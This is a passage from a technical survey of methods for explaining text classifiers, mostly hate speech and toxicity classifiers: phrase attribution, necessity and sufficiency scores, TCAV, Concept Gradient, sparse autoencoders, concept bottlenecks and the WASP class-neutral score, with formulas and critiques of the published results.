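The words in "not a thief" act together, so any method that scores single words has to divide their joint effect between them. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) describe the same problem in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, using the phrase "not interesting" in a film review. Deleting *interesting* makes the review less negative, so a method that scores words by deleting them scores *interesting* as negative.

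Their solution is to score whole phrases in a way that depends less on the surrounding words. The method, called sampling and occlusion, has a language model replace the *N* words around a phrase many times over. Each time, the program runs the classifier with and without the phrase. The score is the average difference:

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[s(x') - s(x' \setminus p)\right]$$

Here *p* is the phrase, *x′* is the text with new neighbouring words, *x′ \ p* is the same text with the phrase masked, and *s* is the classifier's score. Scoring *very* in "The film is very interesting" with one neighbour on each side involves using the language model to generate replacements for *is* and *interesting*.

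Comparing a phrase's score with those of its parts shows what the combination adds. If *not* scored −0.5, *interesting* +2.0 and *not interesting* −1.8, the two words would add up to +1.5, so combining them would contribute −3.3.

If *N* is large enough to cover the whole sentence, the score becomes the phrase's average effect over all texts that contain it, which is already a global score. Jin and colleagues generate these texts with a language model because most phrases are too rare in the training data.

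Kennedy and colleagues, who later used such scores to retrain classifiers, averaged them over posts from the social network Gab to rank words for hate speech. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, show the top 20. Most are slurs or group names such as *jews* and *muslim*, but the list also includes *nihon*, *niro* and *nitrous*, which start with the same two letters as the top-ranked slur. The classifier was a BERT model, which splits unusual words into fragments, so it may have been reacting to a fragment that these words share with the slur. The three words are probably also rare on Gab, and a plain average does not filter out rare words.

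Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026), in *X-MuTeST*, score words through the phrases that contain them. Their method runs the classifier on every single word, pair and triple of neighbouring words in a comment, each without the rest of the text. The score of word *t* in comment *S* is:

$$E(t) = 0.5\,D_1(t) + 0.3\,D_2(t) + 0.2\,D_3(t)$$

*D₁* is the absolute difference between the classifier's outputs for the whole comment and for the word alone. *D₂* is the average difference for the pairs that contain the word, and *D₃* is the average for the triples that contain it.

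The printed formula seems to give the wrong words high scores. Suppose a comment scores 0.95 for hate, *troll* alone scores 0.90 and *the* alone scores 0.10. The difference from the comment's score is 0.05 for *troll* and 0.85 for *the*, so *the* looks far more important. Taking the absolute value also discards the direction of a word's effect, as it does with SHAP.

The experiments don't show the failure this would suggest. Rehman and colleagues asked people to mark the words that made Hindi, Telugu and English comments hateful, then compared their method's scores with LIME's on the same classifiers. Their method's top words matched the marked words better than LIME's in all 12 comparisons, though often only slightly. Masking those top words also lowered the classifier's confidence more than masking LIME's in ten of the 12. A method that favoured words like *the* probably couldn't do this,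 so the code may differ from the printed formula.

Their final system combines these words with a list from Llama 3.1, a separate language model. The combined list matches human choices even better, but Llama's words depend on how Llama processes the comment, so they are not evidence about the classifier.

### Necessary words and sufficient words

"That silly troll again" is still labeled offensive after either *silly* or *troll* is deleted, so each word is sufficient for the label but neither is necessary. Deletion is closer to a test of necessity, while the Anchor method is closer to a test of sufficiency. A list of anchors could therefore mislead someone who wants to know which word to change so that a comment is no longer removed, because that depends on which words are necessary.

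Balkır and colleagues give every word a separate score for each. Their example is "I hate women". For a good hate speech classifier, *women* should be necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. But it should not be sufficient, because most sentences that mention women are harmless. They define necessity (*N*) and sufficiency (*S*) as:

$$N = P\left(f(c_{i \leftarrow a'}) = y' \mid c_i = a,\; f(c) = y\right)$$

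$$S = P\left(f(c_{i \leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\; f(c) = y'\right)$$

Here *c* is a text similar to the original, *a* is the word in position *i*, *a′* is a replacement, *y* is the original label and *y′* is the other label. The arrow means putting a word into that position. Necessity is the chance that replacing the word changes the label from hateful to not hateful. Sufficiency is the chance that inserting the word into a text labeled not hateful changes the label to hateful.

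The researchers estimate necessity and sufficiency by rewriting parts of the sentence. For necessity, the program replaces the word, sometimes along with others, and checks how often the label changes. For sufficiency, it keeps the word, replaces others and checks how often the label stays the same. A language model writes the replacements, about 100 for each word. The researchers trained it only on harmless comments, because otherwise a word such as *Muslims* might prompt it to write something hateful, which the classifier would correctly flag.

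They trained two BERT classifiers on each of three datasets, one to detect hate speech and one to detect abuse in general. They scored the identity terms in hateful test sentences about women and Muslims. Then they checked how often each classifier wrongly flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same groups. The table shows the results for *Muslims*, along with the average SHAP score.

| Classifier | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP | Harmless sentences flagged |
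|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 96% |

The two abuse classifiers trained on the Founta and Davidson datasets had almost the same SHAP score, but one flagged 78% of harmless sentences and the other 22%. Their sufficiency scores did differ, at 0.82 and 0.41 respectively. LIME did worse, giving *Muslims* an average score slightly below zero in the Davidson hate classifier, even though that classifier flagged 78% of harmless sentences. For *women*, three classifiers had sufficiency scores below 0.35, and each flagged only 2% of harmless sentences.

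Necessity scores help reveal a different kind of error. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity scores for both groups, which suggests that its labels depend little on who or what a comment attacks. It flagged 37% of sentences that attack objects, such as complaints about cauliflower. The Vidgen hate classifier, which had the highest necessity scores, flagged none. The abuse classifier also flagged 72% of attacks on individuals. The researchers count these flags as errors because the attacks are not hate speech, but a classifier trained to find abuse arguably should flag them.

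Sufficiency is linked to false alarms partly because of how it is measured. The program surrounds *Muslims* with harmless text and checks whether the classifier flags the result, which is close to testing the classifier on harmless sentences about Muslims. The replacement text also varies in quality and gets worse as the program replaces more of the sentence. Even so, SHAP and LIME scored the same words in the same hateful sentences, and neither reliably identified the classifiers that would flag harmless sentences.

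## How is a concept scored inside a classifier?

A concept such as negative emotion can be expressed in hundreds of words, including *disgusting* and *vile*, so deleting one word shows only what that word contributes. But a classifier represents each text as a vector, and the vectors of texts that share a concept often differ from those of other texts in the same direction. Researchers can score the concept by calculating how the logit would change if a text's vector moved in that direction.

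### Directions that stand for concepts

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the most widely used method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), for image classifiers. One of the paper's examples tests whether stripes affect a classifier's recognition of zebras. TCAV doesn't require retraining the classifier, and users can test any concept they can illustrate with examples. For some concepts, about 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

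To apply TCAV to negative emotion, a researcher collects texts that express it and random texts, then runs both sets through the classifier. At a chosen layer, each text produces a vector of numbers called activations. The researcher then trains a second, linear classifier to separate the vectors of the concept texts from those of the random texts. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to the flat boundary between the two sets, pointing towards the concept texts.

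The next step is to compute how the logit responds to a tiny movement in that direction:

$$S_C(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

Here *f(x)* is the vector of activations for text *x*, *h* is the rest of the classifier, which turns activations into the logit, and *v_C* is the CAV, scaled to length one. The gradient *∇h* gives the rate at which the logit rises with each activation. With only two activations, a gradient of (0.3, −0.1) and a CAV of (0.8, 0.6) would give a dot product of 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18. This is positive, so a small step along the CAV would raise the logit, and the concept counts in favour of the label for this text.

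The TCAV score is the share of texts for which the result is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_C = \frac{|\{x \in X : S_C(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

Kim and colleagues compute it over all the inputs that have the label in question, which makes it a global explanation.

Any set of examples, even a random one, produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random examples, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. Other researchers instead compare the scores with those of random "concepts". Neither test guarantees that a CAV represents the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, because the CAV reflected what CEOs tend to wear.

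TCAV changes the classifier's internal numbers rather than the text, and the new numbers may not match any text a person could write. A high score is therefore evidence for the score claim, but it doesn't show that editing a comment would change its label.

Counting positive results also ignores their size. This matters most for simple classifiers such as the linear probe that Păduraru and colleagues trained on CivilComments. The probe's gradient with respect to the embedding is 100 times the class's weights for every comment, so a given CAV would produce the same result each time and the TCAV score could only be 0 or 1. The informative number would be the dot product of the weights and the concept's vector, which is close to what BEE uses to rank phrases.

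### Does negative emotion settle the label?

A concept can raise a classifier's score in every comment yet rarely decide the label. In a 2023 study, Nejadgholi and colleagues looked for classifiers in which negative emotion decides the label too often. They call a concept globally sufficient for a label if every text that contains the concept has the label. Balkır and colleagues' sufficiency scores described one word in one text, whereas global sufficiency applies across all texts.

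A classifier that flags every comment expressing negative emotion as abusive has learned a false global sufficiency, because negative emotion alone does not make a comment abusive. Such a classifier could silence people who write about discrimination against them.

The researchers compared three public classifiers built on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. They named each classifier after its training data: Civil Comments, Jigsaw and TweetEval. The concept was the use of negative emotion words to describe a protected group, such as Muslims or disabled people.

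As a baseline, they used 280 sentences from HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate speech classifiers. Half were hateful, such as "[IDENTITY] are disgusting", with the name of a group in place of the brackets. The other half objected to such remarks, as in "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting." The concept is present in both halves, so a classifier has to use the context to tell them apart. The researchers measured accuracy at every decision threshold from 0 to 1, took the area under the resulting curve and subtracted it from 1. Because the halves are equal in size, this false-sufficiency score simplifies to:

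$$\text{False sufficiency} = \frac{1 - (\bar{p}_{\text{hateful}} - \bar{p}_{\text{harmless}})}{2}$$

The two averages are the mean probabilities of abuse that the classifier gives to each half. A classifier scores 0 if it is perfect and fully confident, and 0.5 if it gives both halves the same average.

The Civil Comments classifier scored 0.41, Jigsaw 0.40 and TweetEval 0.50. These scores mean that the average probability was about 18 percentage points higher for hateful sentences than for harmless ones in Civil Comments, 20 points higher in Jigsaw, and about the same in TweetEval. A classifier that flagged nothing would also score 0.5, so the score alone can't prove over-reliance on the concept. But all three classifiers flagged most of the hateful sentences and most of the harmless ones over a wide range of thresholds, which suggests over-reliance.

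People have to write and label a challenge set like this one, so the researchers tested whether TCAV could replace it. They generated unlabelled sentences of the form "Muslims are disgusting" from a list of more than 360 words for anger and disgust. Each CAV separated 50 of these sentences from 200 random tweets. They then computed the usual TCAV score, which they call the direction score, on 2,000 tweets. They also added a magnitude score, which keeps the size of the positive results:

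$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{\mathrm{mag}} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X,\; S_C(x) > 0} S_C(x)$$

The averages for random concepts are in brackets.

| Classifier | False sufficiency | Direction | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.41 | 0.67 (0.5) | 0.05 (0.00) |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1 (0.7) | 0.04 (0.05) |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1 (0.7) | 0.15 (0.01) |

TweetEval stands apart from the other datasets on the magnitude score, as it does on the challenge set, but not on the direction score, where Jigsaw also scores 1. For Civil Comments, the magnitude score differs significantly from that of random concepts, but the direction score does not, and the random concepts' direction scores vary widely. For Jigsaw, the direction score differs significantly and the magnitude score does not. The challenge set results for these two, 0.41 and 0.40, are too close to show which relies more on the concept.

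A second experiment better tests whether the methods agree. It used groups such as doctors and football players, and a separate challenge set of 80 sentences for each of four emotions. Each cell below gives the false-sufficiency score, then the magnitude score.

| Emotion | Civil Comments | Jigsaw | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.36 / 0.20 |
| Anger | 0.35 / 0.02 | 0.28 / 0.05 | 0.36 / 0.17 |
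| Sadness | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.11 |
| Fear | 0.25 / 0.01 | 0.22 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.13 |

The two measures agree about TweetEval, which has the highest score on both for every emotion, but they disagree about the other two classifiers. For all four emotions, the challenge set suggests that Civil Comments relies on the concept more than Jigsaw does, while the magnitude score suggests the opposite. For anger, Civil Comments does almost as badly as TweetEval on the challenge set, yet its magnitude score is about a ninth of TweetEval's. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the results are in line with each other, but this is true only of TweetEval's top ranking.

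The challenge sets are too small to show which measure is wrong. Each came from only ten sentence templates, so some may be harder than others. Magnitude scores also have a problem, because doubling all of a classifier's logits would double its magnitude score without changing any label. TCAV seems able to find a classifier that relies far too much on a concept, but this evidence doesn't support using it to rank fairly similar classifiers.

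### The same sentiment about different people

A year earlier, *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) had used TCAV to test whether a classifier treats sentiment the same way no matter who it is about. The classifier, another RoBERTa model trained on CivilComments, predicts toxicity and subtypes such as insult and threat. Its developers had already trained it to make fewer mistakes on harmless comments that mention identity groups.

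The researchers chose 100 adjectives for each of five sentiment levels and put them into the sentence "They are …". Their CAVs were simpler than those of Kim and colleagues, since each was the average vector of 50 such sentences. They also added the sentences to random tweets and measured how much the probability of toxicity rose, which tests a concept's effect on real text.

| Words in "They are …" | TCAV score for toxicity | Average rise in probability |
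|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Negative | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.01 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 |
| Very positive | 0 | −0.01 |
| Profane | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Very negative or very positive | 0.01 | 0.11 |

For most of these concepts, a high TCAV score goes with a clear rise in probability. The exception is the last row, which mixes very negative words with very positive ones. Its sentences raised the probability almost as much as the negative ones did, but their TCAV score was close to zero. The rise of 0.11 is consistent with half of the sentences raising the probability by 0.22 and the other half having almost no effect.

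The researchers see this as a strength of TCAV because it gives high scores only to concepts the classifier has learned as coherent features. It is also a risk, because someone who defines a concept too broadly could get a low score and wrongly conclude that the examples have no effect on the classifier.

The researchers then replaced "They" with the names of groups. With "These people", the scores followed the same pattern as before. With "Gay people", "Black people" and "Muslims", the scores for toxicity and insult stayed high even when the adjectives were very positive. Adding "Black people are wonderful" to a conversation would tend to make this classifier rate the conversation as more toxic. With "Disabled people", the classifier did not respond even to very negative adjectives. Of the seven groups, only women showed the expected pattern for both labels.

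Negative sentiment could therefore rank high among concepts for "toxic" and still poorly predict how the classifier treats a comment about one of these groups. The study covers only one sentence pattern, so other ways of expressing sentiment might give different results.

### Concepts that bend

A CAV is a single direction, so it assumes that a concept looks the same everywhere in the classifier's internal space. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, point out that this does not hold in general. Their method replaces the fixed direction with a second model that predicts how strongly a text expresses the concept. For one concept, the score is:

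$$\mathrm{CG}(x) = \frac{\nabla g(x) \cdot \nabla f(x)}{\lVert \nabla g(x) \rVert^2}$$

Here *f* is the classifier's output and *g* is the concept model's. The formula gives the change in *f* per unit change in *g* when the text's vector moves in the direction that raises *g* fastest. If a small movement in that direction raises *g* by 0.02 and *f* by 0.01, the score is 0.5. The direction can differ from text to text, whereas with a linear concept model it would be the same for all texts.

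Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection*, applied this to a RoBERTa classifier that they trained on 36,000 comments from CivilComments. Their concepts were five subtypes of toxicity that raters had marked in the comments. A RoBERTa model predicted these subtypes with 89.6% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression. They take this gap as evidence that the concepts are not linear. The comparison is suggestive, but part of the gap may arise because the RoBERTa model could also adjust its last layer to the task.

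The table gives the average scores for toxic comments that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Concept | Concept Gradient | CAV |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.091 | 0.079 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.055 | 0.111 |
| Obscene | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| Identity attack | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Threat | 0.030 | 0.029 |

The methods rank different concepts first, although they explain the same classifier on the same comments. For non-toxic comments that the classifier wrongly flagged, Concept Gradient gave all five concepts negative scores, while the CAVs gave positive scores to obscene and sexually explicit content. Garg and colleagues consider the positive scores counterintuitive and suggest that the linear assumption caused them. They may be right, but they had only 71 such comments and no independent measure of the correct sign. They could have obtained one by making some comments more or less obscene and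 rerunning the classifier.

They also checked whether the classifier relied too much on particular words. A large language model read the classifier's 232 mistakes and named the words it considered responsible, so the list reflects the language model's opinion, not the classifier's gradients. The researchers then trained a classifier on 4,000 comments, once with and once without 1,000 additional toxic sentences that avoided one group of these words. The additions raised the number of mistakes on 200 new comments from 18 to 24, and all six extra mistakes were false alarms. This reveals little about the words, because the additions also raised the toxic share of the training data from 50% to 60%, which could make any classifier flag more comments.

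### Finding concepts first and naming them later

TCAV and Concept Gradient can only score concepts that somebody thought to test. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts candidate concepts from the classifier's activations, and people name them afterwards. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for exploring these concepts. Its main example is a BERT model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology.

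The classifier splits each article into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by 768 activations. The autoencoder is a small neural network that converts these activations into a longer list of numbers and back again:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here *h* holds the 768 activations, *z* holds 6,144 numbers called features, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. The function *σ* keeps eight of the features for each token and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* to make *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible. Each feature has its own column in *W_dec*, and that column is a direction in the classifier's activation space, much like a CAV. Limiting each token to eight features is meant to make each feature represent a single recognizable idea.

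The tool shows the passages in which a feature is most active, and the user names the feature after what they have in common. One feature responded to sports statistics, another to hostages and another to two Nintendo games consoles. The strongest examples can make a feature look more precise than it is. For example, the top passages for one feature were about nuclear weapons, but weaker ones were about international conflict in general. A feature for the space shuttle also responded weakly to the word *shuttled* in a story unrelated to space.

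To rank the features, SAEfarer takes all the articles in which a feature is active and compares the classifier's predictions with the true labels. It ranks features for "sports" by the share of these articles that the classifier labelled as sports. Users can also look for mistakes, for example by ranking features by the share of these articles that were about technology but were labelled as business.

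This method also relies on counting, but with features in place of words and predictions in place of human labels. It has the same weakness as PMI, because a feature that is active in just one sports article scores 100%. The tool shows how often each feature is active, so users can spot such cases. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings show correlation, not causation, so a highly ranked feature may not affect the prediction.

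Five PhD students tried the tool and found the rankings helpful, but they couldn't interpret some features and couldn't reproduce the behaviour of others with their own text. One reason is that a feature's activity on a word can depend on parts of the article outside the displayed passage.

### Choosing concepts by their effect

HI-concept, the method that outperformed ConceptSHAP on film reviews, rewards a concept's effect on predictions during training, which is one way to avoid concepts that merely correlate with them. *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a review that calls a film "a hot mess". A method could extract a weather concept from the word *hot*, because *hot* often occurs with *mess*, even though removing that concept would leave the prediction unchanged.

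HI-concept learns a small number of directions, ten in the main experiments. It measures how strongly each one is present in a text, and a small neural network rebuilds the classifier's internal vector from those ten numbers. Training rewards rebuilt vectors that stay close to the originals and lead to the same predictions. It also removes concepts at random and rewards changes in the output:

$$L_{\mathrm{causal}} = -\sum_{c \in S}\sum_{x} \left| h(\hat{v}_x \setminus c) - h(\hat{v}_x) \right|$$

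Here *S* is the set of removed concepts, *v̂_x* is the rebuilt vector for text *x*, *v̂_x \ c* is the same vector rebuilt without concept *c*, and *h* is the rest of the classifier. Training minimises *L*, so the minus sign favours concepts whose removal makes a large difference.

With the causal term, removing one concept from a BERT news classifier caused an average change of 10.5 percentage points in the share of predictions that the rebuilt vectors reproduced. Without the term, the change was about 3 points. The full set of concepts reproduced 99.9% of the predictions with or without the term, so it increased the effect without making the reconstruction less accurate.

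HI-concept's apparent advantage is even greater on Llama, a larger language model, where removing a concept caused a change of 27.8 points, compared with 2.8 for ConceptSHAP. ConceptSHAP's concepts reproduced only 17% of Llama's predictions before any were removed, compared with 82% for HI-concept's, so removing one could not have much effect.

These figures show that the causal term works as intended, but they are weaker evidence that the classifier itself relies on the ten concepts. Zhao and colleagues removed concepts from rebuilt vectors rather than from texts, and the network that rebuilds the vectors was trained under the same reward. That network could have learned to make the output depend heavily on each concept, even if the original classifier spreads the same information more widely.

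A concept can have a large effect without having a clear meaning. The most influential HI-concept for the BERT news classifier had *us*, *bush*, *eu* and *china* among its top words, which suggests politics, but also *new*, *high* and *gt*. ConceptSHAP's most influential concept had about the same effect and mixed *apple* and *NASA* with *super* and *game*.

The concepts that HI-concept finds seem to help people predict a classifier's label. Participants who read news articles guessed the label correctly 80.5% of the time with HI-concept's highlights and keywords, 72.5% without help, and 68.5% with ConceptSHAP's highlights and keywords.

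*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) adapts sparse autoencoders to the same goal. Its method, ClassifSAE, trains an autoencoder on one vector per sentence while training a small classifier to reproduce the original model's labels from a subset of the autoencoder's features. This pushes label-relevant information into that subset. Another loss term limits how many sentences can activate the same feature, because without it some features were active in a very large share of sentences.

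They also noticed that the usual measure of a concept's effect is biased towards common concepts. Suppose a concept is present in 1% of comments and removing it changes the label of half of them. Removing it then changes only 0.5% of all labels. A concept present in every comment that changes 2% of labels would look four times as important, although it rarely matters to any particular comment. Le Bail and colleagues therefore report both the average over all texts, which helps to show what drives most decisions, and the average over texts that contain the concept, which is more useful for understanding a rare insult.

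In tests with seven language models and four datasets, ClassifSAE's concepts were more coherent than HI-concept's but had less effect on predictions. Le Bail and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between causality and interpretability. They measured coherence by using a separate embedding model to compare the sentences that activate the same concept, so "more interpretable" here does not mean that people found the concepts easier to understand.

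### Classifiers that decide through adjectives

A concept bottleneck model scores each text on a fixed list of named concepts, then computes the label from those scores alone, so there is no need to search a finished classifier for concepts. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) built one for hate speech and replies that oppose it. The concepts in their Speech Concept Bottleneck Model are adjectives, such as *derogatory*, *sexist* and *respectful*, that social scientists helped choose.

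For each adjective, the system asks Llama whether the adjective describes the text. The score is the probability that Llama's answer begins with "yes". Using the probability instead of a generated answer means that the same text always gets the same score. The scores form a vector *v*, which then passes through a gate:

$$z = \mathrm{sigmoid}(Wv) \odot v$$

The sigmoid function turns each number in *Wv* into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies each adjective's score by the corresponding value. A small neural network with one hidden layer turns the result, *z*, into probabilities for the labels.

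Once Llama has produced the scores, they are the only information about the text that affects the label. Anyone with the model can therefore lower the score for *sexist*, rerun the last steps and see whether the label changes. But no single weight measures how much *sexist* counts, because the gate for each adjective depends on the scores of all the others, and the hidden layer combines them further.

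A linear model would provide such weights, and the experiments suggest that using one would reduce accuracy only slightly. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on the same adjective scores. It reached an F1 score of 0.777 on a set of German tweets, compared with 0.781 for their own model. The largest gap on any of the five datasets was 0.602 to 0.630. The weights would describe exactly how the adjective scores determine the margin, as in a bag-of-words regression.

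The published list for their own model is less direct. For each class, it ranks adjectives by their average value in *z* over the texts the model correctly assigned to that class. This shows which adjectives are most active in hate speech, but in the network that follows, an active adjective could still have little effect on the label's score or even lower it.

Other results suggest caution about treating the listed adjectives as reasons for a label. For Reddit comments, the top eight adjectives for hate speech included *disrespectful*, *vile* and *sexist*. The researchers then trained a version that discourages overlap between the adjectives for different classes. Its F1 score was almost the same (0.574 instead of 0.581), but its top eight adjectives for hate speech were all new, including *hateful*, *defamatory* and *skeptical*.

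Shuffling one adjective's scores among the texts also barely changed accuracy in most cases. The clearest exception was *insulting*, where shuffling lowered the F1 score on the German tweets by 0.037. Many of the adjectives probably carry overlapping information, so the model can do without almost any one of them. This fits with the finding that accuracy on new texts stopped improving noticeably after about 100 adjectives.

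How Llama turns a comment into adjective scores remains as opaque as the workings of any other classifier. For one hateful reply, the top adjectives included *sexist* and *gender discriminatory*, which described the post being answered, although the prompt asked only about the reply. The scores also depend on the prompt's wording. When the researchers added a definition of each adjective to the prompt, the new scores for the German tweets correlated at only 0.63 with the old ones, but the F1 score barely changed, from 0.781 to 0.778.

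## How is a class-neutral score computed?

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues fixed their list of adjectives before training a classifier. BEE trains the classifier first, then searches for phrases whose embeddings point in the same direction as a class's weights.

*WASP* (Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2024) first presented the method under that name, short for "weight-space approach to detecting spuriousness". The method is designed to find spurious correlations, so it removes wording related to the classes and ranks what remains by the class-neutral score.

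### Training the probe

The code Păduraru and colleagues published for *WASP* runs every comment through mGTE once and saves the embeddings, because training never changes mGTE. It later embeds candidate phrases with the same model. Comments, phrases and class weights are therefore vectors in the same space, and a dot product can compare any two of them.

The class weights start as the embeddings of the class names, so they form a crude classifier before any training. This classifier gives each comment the label whose name has the embedding more similar to the comment's, and it labels about 80% of comments correctly.

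Training then moves both sets of weights. In ordinary gradient descent, each batch of comments would change the "offensive" weights in proportion to this sum:

$$\Delta w_{\text{off}} \propto \sum_x \left(y(x) - p(x)\right) M(x)$$

Here *y(x)* is 1 if comment *x* has the label "offensive" and 0 if not, *p(x)* is the classifier's current probability for "offensive", and *M(x)* is the comment's embedding. An offensive comment with a probability of 60% pulls the "offensive" weights towards its embedding with a strength of 0.4, compared with 0.01 for one with a probability of 99%. Non-offensive comments push these weights away from their embeddings. The "non-offensive" weights change by the same amount in the opposite direction.

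A phrase can affect the weights in this way. If many offensive comments contain *troll*, their embeddings probably share a component, which builds up in the sum while the unrelated parts tend to cancel out. The trained weights are only roughly the weighted sum of classes and concepts that Păduraru and colleagues describe, because their training algorithm, AdamW, adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and the program rescales the weight vector to length one after every update.

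The researchers also make both classes count equally in training, although offensive comments are much rarer. If 8% of comments are offensive, each one counts 11.5 times as much as a harmless one. An ideal classifier trained this way would flag a comment if more than 8% of comments like it were offensive, whereas with ordinary training the threshold would be 50%. A phrase can therefore score above zero for "offensive" even if most comments that contain it are harmless.

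The trained weights also partly reflect their initial values. In a blog post for bit-ml, the name under which they publish their code, the researchers call the difference between the trained and initial weights "drift" and describe it as what training rewarded. But they compute the score from the trained weights rather than the drift. If *vulgar* started with a similarity of 0.60 to the name "offensive" and 0.55 to "non-offensive", and training changed neither, it would still score 0.05, although the classifier had learned nothing about it from the comments.

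This doesn't matter for explaining the classifier's labels, since the classifier uses the same trained weights. But someone who wants to know what the classifier learned from the dataset could also compute each phrase's score with the initial weights and look at the change.

### Choosing and filtering the phrases

Păduraru and colleagues extract candidate phrases from the comments with YAKE, a program that picks out keywords by features such as how often and where they occur. They take the top 256 phrases of up to three words and the top 256 of up to five, so the candidates also include single words.

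Filtering left 587 candidates for CivilComments. Two lists of 256 hold at most 512, so the researchers probably ran YAKE more than once for each length, perhaps on each class separately. That is still few candidates for such a large dataset. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, had 368,170. Many insults probably never became candidates for CivilComments, so they can't appear on the list, however strongly the classifier responds to them.

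The first filter uses Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt contains a description of one or more concepts, a phrase, an instruction to remove any instance of the concepts from the phrase, and four worked examples. In one example, the concept is "dogs and any specific species of dogs", and "a golden retriever with a bone" becomes "bone".

A program then extracts the text between quotation marks from Llama's answer. It drops the phrase if there is no quoted text or if that text contains a word that was not in the original. Finally, it trims common words such as *the* and *of* from both ends and drops the phrase if nothing is left.

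The second filter uses WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. It removes words that appear in a class name or that WordNet lists as broader or narrower terms for a class. For example, *pelican* is a narrower term than *bird*, so the filter would remove it in a task about birds. The rest of the phrase becomes a candidate unless only common words are left. The program deletes duplicates but keeps singular and plural forms as separate candidates, because a word that occurs only in the plural could reveal something about the data.

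The researchers illustrate the first filter with Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, using text from a captioning model. Llama shortened "bird sitting on a boat" to "boat", while GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they tried as an alternative, returned "sitting on a boat". The scored phrase therefore does not always occur in the data, and it can depend on which language model did the filtering.

Llama also reduced "yellow and black bird standing" to "standing", which removes the colours along with the bird. GPT-3.5 kept the colours. The automatic checks can't catch this kind of mistake because they detect only words Llama added, not words it wrongly removed.

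Both filters are better suited to birds than to insults. People largely agree on what counts as a bird, and WordNet lists hundreds of kinds. But WordNet links broader and narrower terms only for nouns and verbs, and the noun *offensive* means a military attack, so the WordNet filter would remove little more than the class name unless someone gives it another term, such as *insult*. Llama could remove insults, depending on how the prompt describes the concept.

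### The score

Each remaining phrase *c* gets a score for each class *k*:

$$s_k(c) = w_k \cdot M(c) - \min_{k'} \, w_{k'} \cdot M(c)$$

The first term is the phrase's similarity to the weights of class *k*. The second is its lowest similarity to the weights of any class, including *k*.

With two classes, this becomes simpler. Let *a* be the phrase's similarity to the "offensive" weights and *b* its similarity to the "non-offensive" weights. If *a* is larger, the lowest similarity is *b* and the score for "offensive" is *a* − *b*. If *b* is larger, the lowest similarity is *a* itself and the score is zero. In short:

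$$s_{\text{off}}(c) = a - \min(a,b) = \max(0,\, a-b)$$

A phrase with similarities of 0.40 and 0.35 scores 0.05 for "offensive" and 0 for "non-offensive". No phrase can have a positive score for both classes.

Păduraru and colleagues also define a negative score, for phrases that count against a class, by reversing the sign of every similarity. The same phrase's negative score for "non-offensive" is −0.35 − (−0.40), which is again 0.05. They prove that with two classes, a phrase's positive score for one class always equals its negative score for the other. Separate lists of negative phrases would therefore add nothing for CivilComments.

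The algorithm they describe differs slightly from the formula. It subtracts the lowest similarity to a *different* class, so with two classes the score is *a* − *b*, even when that is negative. The formula turns every negative score into zero, but the two versions rank phrases with positive scores in the same order. Some of their published scores must come from the algorithm. For example, in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs that they sort by hair colour, the top phrase for "blonde hair" is *yellow*, with a score of −0.021.

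### Subtracting the highest rival instead

The blog post for bit-ml gives another form of the score, which subtracts the similarity of the closest rival:

$$\mathrm{spur}_k(c) = w_k \cdot M(c) - \max_{j \neq k} \, w_j \cdot M(c)$$

The post uses cosine similarity, which equals the dot product when all vectors have length one. With two classes, each class has only one rival, so the post's formula also gives *a* − *b*. The choice does not change the order of the phrases listed for "offensive".

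It makes a large difference with three or more classes. Suppose that a phrase has these similarities:

| Class | Similarity | Paper's score | Blog's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
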